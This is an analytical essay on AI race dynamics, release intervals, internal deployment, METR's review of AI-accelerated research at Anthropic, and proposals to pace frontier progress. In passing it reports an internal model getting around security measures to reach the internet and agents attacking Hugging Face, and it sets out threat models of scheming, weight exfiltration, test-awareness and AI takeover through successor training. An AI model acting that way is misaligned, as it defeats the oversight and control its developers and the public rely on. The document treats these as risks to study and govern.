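The average interval between releases is 82 days for Anthropic and 80 for OpenAI. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.8 and, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, so those two steps took between five and eight weeks each on average. Outside testers have even less time because they have to keep up with several companies. Between 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026, these two companies alone released six of the models in the table, about one every five weeks.

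Developers can learn even less than these figures suggest before they commit to the next model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and the company had planned to start pretraining its next generation that same month (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). On that schedule, people outside the company would have had at most three weeks with the newest model before work on its successor began, though staff had presumably used it for longer.

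Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days to test a model where they once had weeks. They also said that several testing groups often share one connection to a model, with a cap on usage, so a large test may not fit into the time available. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes both problems to companies granting access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, which presumably makes it harder to insist on more time.

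Axios gives no figures for how common this is, and rivalry may not be the whole cause. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, explains that reasoning methods let the company improve models with less training than before, and therefore release them more often. OpenAI planned to keep up by relying on automated tests, with occasional slower expert studies to check that the tests measured the right things.

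OpenAI has also named a pace that it considers too fast. AI systems could speed up its research so much that an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If that pace continued for several months, OpenAI fears that it could no longer find and reduce new risks in time.

### Why each developer hurries

Imagine two companies, North and South, that share a market worth 100. Each can study its latest model for either two months or six before building the next. If they choose the same period, they split the market equally. If only one chooses two months, its models become better than its rival's and it takes 70. But each company that chooses two months also creates a risk of a serious accident. That risk costs North and South an average of 15 each, because an accident at either company would bring both of them new laws and frightened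 customers.

| | South studies for six months | South studies for two months |
|---|---|---|
| **North studies for six months** | North 50, South 50 | North 15, South 55 |
| **North studies for two months** | North 55, South 15 | North 20, South 20 |

Whatever South does, North earns 5 more by hurrying, and the same is true of South. So both hurry and earn 20 each, although they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

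This result holds because hurrying gains a company 20 in sales and costs it only 15 in risk. If the cost were 25, perhaps because courts made companies pay for more of the harm, each would study for six months whatever the other did. In practice, much of the harm from an accident falls on people who own neither company, and North and South have no commercial reason to count it.

A promise to take six months would not be enough, because neither company can easily see what the other is doing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made this point about pauses in June. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that quietly continues while others stop could take the lead.

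Carlsmith argues in another essay that the incentives may be less destructive when the accident is human extinction. In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world order is also somewhere between what the two countries want.

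If the rival is going to rush, you should rush too, since your victory is both safer and more to your liking. But if the rival is going to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Say that your victory is worth 1 to you, the rival's is worth *v*, and the shared outcome is worth the average. Then waiting is better when:

0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2 > 0.5, so *v* > 1/9

A country would gain by rushing alone only if it saw its rival's victory as almost worthless. That makes the situation a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. A country that assumes its rival will rush can therefore cause the race it fears. Carlsmith adds that a player who does not believe in the danger may rush regardless.

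The stag hunt may describe a decision to build a system that its makers think could kill everyone. The prisoner's dilemma seems to better describe a decision to cut a week from testing, because the added risk to the company is small and the commercial gain is immediate. A company could make many such decisions without choosing to take an enormous risk.

### The racing model

A more formal version of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI:

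- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team.

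The number *e* measures the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. Time spent studying the last model is one kind of precaution, so *s*, the level of precaution, can represent the length of the observation period.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

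*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
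|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely. In this table, more teams also make it more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

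The surprising finding is that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability. When they know everyone's, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that knows its rival is close behind therefore takes very few precautions. AI companies are in roughly this position, since they can see from benchmarks and capability indexes how close their rivals are. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in a passage that Constantin quotes, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader can slow down without losing first place, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but with a lead of a few months it can do so for only a few months.

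The model concerns information about capability. Information about caution could have the opposite effect, because in a stag hunt, a company that sees its rival spend six months studying an AI model has a reason to do the same. This suggests that companies might do more good by publishing how long they studied each AI model than by publishing another capability score.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. In the model, teams compete in a single race with one winner, each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody learns from small accidents along the way. AI companies compete over many generations and can respond to what the others did last time, which gives them more chances both to cooperate and to reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues expect that in a long race each team would keep reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

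### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

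These conditions rule out a simple race to the bottom. If every developer had the same clause and followed it, none could be the first to use it. But one careless company is enough to trigger it, and OpenAI's safeguards then have to be only somewhat better than that company's. The clause doesn't cover the length of testing, so OpenAI can shorten testing without invoking it.

Anthropic's change was larger. As of May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate protections in time. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The July version contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

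| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
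| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to shorten its observation period. The policy still permits a delay in that case, since Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

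Anthropic defends the revision by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as an abandonment of earlier commitments and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers public goals.

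Later in 2026 both companies slowed down anyway. OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Both acknowledged that delay puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise could have had many causes, but if investors do reward caution, a company gains less by hurrying than it does in the example of North and South.

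So developers still have some control over timing despite competition. A developer can evidently accept a delay of six weeks, about half the average interval between the Opus releases. Neither company has shown that it would accept a delay of six months while its rivals carried on.

### What rivals can teach one another

Competition also gives researchers separately built models of similar capability to compare, which a single developer could not. If all of them develop the same fault, the cause is probably something their training has in common. If only one does, its developer can look for what it did differently. But with more models, a fixed number of testers has less time for each, and the comparisons are harder to interpret because companies keep many details of their training secret.

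Amodei argues that companies also copy one another's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Many of Anthropic's recruits have told him they chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure.

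There is some evidence that safety practices spread between AI companies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, which partly supports this account. However, copying a longer observation period would slow a company down in a way that copying a report or a filter does not. Weaker commitments might also spread. Anthropic made its policy depend on what rivals do ten months after OpenAI did, though there is no sign that one decision led to the other.

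Amodei admits that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, its lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore starts two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruiting tactic but worries that some candidates may praise a practice merely to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters.

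Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety, has questioned whether Anthropic's conduct matches its message. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his complaints, which include the weakened scaling policy and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay of Mythos.

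Nobody can know how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so the company's record cannot settle the dispute. But Amodei notes that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying in front. A company slightly behind would put less pressure on the others to hurry, and it could study the leader's released model before taking its own next step.

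## Internal deployment and the models the public does not see

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. By the time a model comes out, the company's staff may have used it for months and started on its successor. Rivals and outside researchers can study only the models a developer releases. A company can therefore take several small steps that the public sees as one large step, or never sees at all.

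### The gap between internal and public models

Suppose time horizons double every *T* months, and the public gets each model *d* months after the company's staff. Then:

internal horizon / public horizon = 2^(*d*/*T*)

With METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months and a delay of six months, the internal model's horizon is about 3.2 times the public model's. If the public model's horizon were 27 hours, the internal model's would be about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The table shows this ratio for other delays and for horizons that double twice as fast.

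| Delay before release | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | about 100 |

A company whose research speeds up therefore gets further ahead of its own public models even if it releases them no later than before.

Delaying every release by the same amount doesn't make the jumps between public models larger, but skipping releases does. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months, each with about 1.8 times the horizon of the last. If it releases every model six months late, customers still see the horizon grow about 1.8 times with each release. If it skips one model, the next release has about 3.2 times the horizon of the previous release, and if it skips two, about 5.7 times. The company's staff still see each 1.8-fold increase,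 so nothing seems unusual to them.

The delay gives staff longer to study a model before the public uses it, which should make the release safer. But anything outsiders find comes late. In this example, the company has finished two more generations by the time customers first try the model.

### Why a model can be dangerous before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why testing a product just before its release suits cars and toys but not powerful AI. A car mostly endangers people once it is on the road, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Somebody might steal it, an employee might secretly misuse it, or the model might pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its parameters to outside computers.

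METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but thieves can still take the parameters. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and improve their security before building a stronger model. It also wanted them to publish their policies and protect whistleblowers.

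Three months later, Apollo Research published a longer account. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, concentrate on the use of AI to do AI research. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company gives its best model to its own researchers, whose labour is the scarcest and most valuable it has.
2. The researchers build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the next one.
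3. The company furthest ahead gains the most from this, so its lead grows. It has a reason to release less and keep its best models for itself.
4. Fewer people outside the company know what its models can do.
5. Either the company loses control of its models without noticing, or a few people gain enormous power without anyone else noticing.

Loss of control could begin with a model that schemes, meaning it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. If the company used such a model to automate its research or replace some of its safety researchers, the model would help build its successor and perhaps help check it. Apollo also fears that a company with a large hidden lead could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, before governments knew they had to respond.

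Apollo recommends testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use the strongest models, and telling selected government agencies what those models can do.

Events since then support the first two steps of Apollo's argument better than the third. OpenAI and Anthropic have released models more often, presumably because customers pay for the research. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, but it announced the model and described it in detail. The incentive Apollo describes could still become stronger, because a model that greatly speeds up research might be worth more to its owner than the revenue from selling access.

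### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies, and Anthropic has published more of it than most. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems. It adds that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

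Anthropic also compared the next steps that Claude and human researchers chose during research sessions. gentic.news reports that the best model chose better than the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much.

Producing more code does not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work then takes:

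0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time

The researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would only be twice as fast, because the other half of the work would still take as long.

Staff polls are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and objected to the staff survey's size, wording and coarse questions. It noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions about risk.

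In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed more regular measures of how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three and planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

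METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

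*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This put unreleased and released models on the same timeline, so METR could measure the steps between models available inside the company rather than between public releases.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's capability index. It compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

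| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. People outside the company could therefore have assessed every released model accurately and still misjudged how fast its successors were coming.

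METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was less sure about other factors, but thought they had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

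A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, draws this conclusion from its public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, or about 2.5 times as fast at the growth rates in the overhang example.

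Cotra then uses a formula like Tadepalli's, but gives research labour and research compute equal exponents of 0.5. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast with the same research compute therefore takes about 6 times as much labour (2.5²). New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra's final guess is higher, at about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally estimate about 12 times.

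The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since both numbers are rough and METR itself distrusts staff estimates. Others would convert between them differently. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it saw with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the model really made staff four times as productive, and guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough to double progress.

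*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had not expected anything like this, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) they all moved their forecasts to 2027 for AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff.

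### What METR could not publish

Anyone outside Anthropic has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That leaves the public mainly with evidence METR considered weaker. According to the report, Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, because an account of why a company's research has sped up might help a rival do the same.

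The published part has some weaknesses. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so messier work may have improved less. Many of the benchmarks have become too easy for the latest models. The estimate of 1.4 when other companies' models are included may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

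Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, so outsiders still cannot confirm one of the three measures Anthropic had proposed in September. One METR investigator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the investigator's work.

The assessment also showed how public and private accounts can differ. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

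The difference between just under two and two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended share-offering documents that it had reached the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

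### Claude Mythos Preview and the case for delay

Withholding a model can protect people even though it widens the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's staff had a first version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. In April the company announced the model but gave it only to a limited number of outside partners, through Project Glasswing. The public still had no access to it four months after staff began using it.

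The case for delay rests on the model's skill at hacking. People who maintain important software can use early access to repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders repair a quarter of the remaining ones each month. After four months, about 316 are left. Defenders repair another 79 in the fifth month, but only 19 in the tenth. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first months of delay, and it shrinks further once a rival releases a comparable model.

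*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written while Anthropic was still withholding the model, argues that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. The essay describes an AI takeover in two stages. A company first uses one AI internally to build a more capable one. The company then releases the second AI, which takes over if it can and wants to. The takeover happens after the release, but the first AI has already shaped the second AI's goals while doing the research.

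On this view, a safety test before release comes too late. An AI able to take over might fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people who want to delay its release. Competition would also push the company to release it, and it might escape or be stolen before then.

According to the essay, delay also means that fewer outsiders can study the best models or use them for safety research, society has less warning of what is coming, and a small group has the most powerful AI to itself. Giving a model to selected partners provides some of the benefits of release, but the essay argues that this is a poor substitute because broad use shows what a model can really do.

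The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that the case for delay may be stronger for biological weapons, where defence is harder. It also concedes that public release helps rivals, who can use the model for research or train their own models on its answers. The author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of release, and is far from confident about the overall conclusion.

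For Mythos Preview, the two arguments mostly concern different dangers. Hacking is an immediate threat, and giving defenders early access was a reasonable response. The takeover argument applies better to an AI that can run most of a company's research. According to the essay, Mythos Preview posed little risk of global catastrophe, so it would have been better to release it soon after training.

The essay's stronger criticism is that Anthropic delayed only the public release. Anthropic's researchers kept using Mythos Preview and estimated that it greatly increased their output. The hacking ability that makes a model too dangerous for the public is no reason to stop staff from using it for research. But this kind of delay does not slow the next step, and it leaves the public further behind when that step comes.

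Customers did get a larger step later, when Opus 5 rose above the trend line that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed close to. Anthropic's staff had seen Mythos Preview's gains months earlier, while most customers got them together with the gains that followed. By then Anthropic had its filter against hacking, so the delay had at least given it time for a safeguard as well as for repairs.

A company can withhold a model without hiding it. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview let people prepare for such models without having one, though people learn much less from reading about a tool than from using it. A company that wants to delay a release can reduce the drawbacks of the delay by saying early on what the model can do.

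### Whether internal use is iterative deployment

Careful internal use fits the definition of iterative deployment, since staff put a model to real use and apply what they learn to the next one. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows that internal use can serve the first of the company's three aims, learning how a model behaves.

Internal deployment is much less useful for the second aim, learning how people misuse a model, because employees are few compared with the public and most have no wish to commit fraud or spread propaganda. By itself it does nothing for the third aim, giving society time to adapt, though publishing detailed reports can help with that.

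What a company learns about a model's behaviour from internal use may not apply to the released version. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. The customer version has more safeguards and fewer permissions, so staff may see faults that customers never would and miss ways that its filters fail in public use.

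These permissions also make failures more harmful. A customer's coding assistant might delete some files, whereas a research assistant with the same fault could damage the training of its successor. This is a problem for premise 2, that failures first appear in forms mild enough to survive, because the newest model gets the most sensitive work first. *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes reversing the order for models close to automating AI research, so that the public uses them before the company's researchers do. Any fault would then show up in lower-stakes work, but attackers would also get the model sooner.

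Internal models can also change without clear steps. Kwon and Casper note that customers want stable versions, while a company can keep adjusting a model it uses itself. If staff retrain it every week, there may be no natural moment to stop, study it and decide whether to continue.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects certain whistleblowers. But as of January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check the summaries, and the law did not specify which changes to a model require an update between them.

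The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that companies put into service for their own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. The code of practice for complying with the Act calls for detailed model reports when a developer puts a model on the market. For internal systems it relies mainly on a general safety framework, though developers must report serious incidents at any stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers fill the gaps by disclosing information on each internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

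Both sets of rules require more of a developer that releases a model than of one that only uses it internally. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model's risks before releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such requirements may delay releases without slowing internal use. SB 53 also counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. Depending on how regulators count the later stages of training, some of the strongest models may fall outside the law.

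Quarterly reporting is also slow compared with the current pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the time the next summary is due, the model described in the last one has only about 56% of the time horizon of the company's newest model.

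## Proposals to control the size and timing of steps

In 2025 OpenAI treated the steady growth of AI capability as good luck. By the end of 2026, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to deliberately limit how fast frontier capability advances so that safety work can keep up, which people in the field call pacing. Pacing would make premise 5 true, that someone controls the size and timing of the steps. Earlier arguments for iterative deployment mostly assumed this premise.

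Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
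- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He and others have since proposed limits on different things, and each proposal has its own loopholes.

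### Tests after every fourfold increase

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic would pause if a model became too dangerous for the protections the company had ready. This limited how far a model could advance between tests, but as long as the results were good, Anthropic could take one fourfold step after another without waiting.

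In the overhang example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes about six months. If a company keeps its training runs the same size and improves only its algorithms, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the same increase takes about nine months.

Developers also have to estimate effective compute. They can count the operations in a training run, but they must judge how much methods have improved since last year. A developer that underestimates the improvement, by mistake or on purpose, will test too late. A rule based only on the size of the pretraining run would also have missed the jump from GPT-4o to o1. Anthropic guarded against this by also requiring tests at fixed intervals.

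Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause and now relies on periodic risk reports. Its current policy also has a threshold based on speed, which is reached when the pace of progress doubles from its earlier rate. A speed threshold suits 2026 better than a rule about distance, since the main worry is now that AI will accelerate AI research. But Anthropic still decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, and METR thought Anthropic might have reached it months before saying so.

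### Common limits on loss

Pachocki proposed "common limits" in November 2026. Developers would agree on a capability level, measured by pretraining loss and other indicators, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour.

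Pachocki is most concerned about the range between 0.68 and 0.70, where he expects the next transformative capabilities. In a passage that David Manheim quotes, he adds that the main methods for auditing models' alignment will probably work less well by then, and that the models will be better at recognising when people are testing or training them. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. He does not say that the first limit should be at 0.70.

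There may be little time to negotiate, because OpenAI's loss would reach 0.70 within months at the 2026 rate. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI thinks another rush of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Naming a milestone in advance improves on Altman's 2023 promise to change OpenAI's plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits, because outsiders can ask whether a company has met the milestone. But somebody still has to judge whether a new monitor works. OpenAI employees told Manheim that the company was not making a specific proposal, so there is no agreed number yet and no one appointed to judge. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, objects that even if it is safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that. If he is right, developers who took the milestone seriously could be stuck at the limit for a long time, and those in a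 hurry would be tempted to accept weak evidence.

A developer could also keep its loss above the limit and improve its models in other ways. Ivanov estimated the effect of this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all the open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, so top scores that had been rising 14 points a year would still rise about 7.

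Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially once a limit left later training as the only way to make progress. Companies would then presumably move their researchers and chips into reinforcement learning, so the pace might fall by less than half.

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks a complete pacing system would also need to cover what loss doesn't measure. Pachocki likewise referred to loss "and other measurements". In practice, a limit would have to apply when a model exceeded the threshold on any one of several measures, since a developer can hold one steady while the others rise.

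### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, which outlines a possible law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would include what he calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models with less and less human work. This ranges from AI writing code to filter training data, which it already does, to a model building its successor, which builds the next, with no human involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of the latter and that no company should allow it.

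To separate the two, he suggests a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him comparing the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

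Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that safety and security work is exempt. As part of the same effort, Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, though *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the 14-day period could lengthen over time.

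Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. The pause may be sensible protection against hacking, but it does not slow internal research. If staff can use a model after 14 days and the public must wait months, the gap between internal and public models will widen.

A waiting period needs exact rules about when it starts and which models it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out one version:

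1. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints.
2. It sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use, a short fingerprint of the exact parameters.
3. For a fixed number of days, at first 10 and perhaps rising to 90, it may use that checkpoint only for safety tests. It may also go on training it.
4. After that, staff may use the checkpoint for other work.

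The auditor could allow early use of a single checkpoint in an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new model could counter.

The hash stops a company from testing one model and then using another, but it does not show whether researchers are secretly using the new model during the wait. Checking that requires someone inside the company with access to its records, which is one reason Amodei considers evaluators with an employee's access so important.

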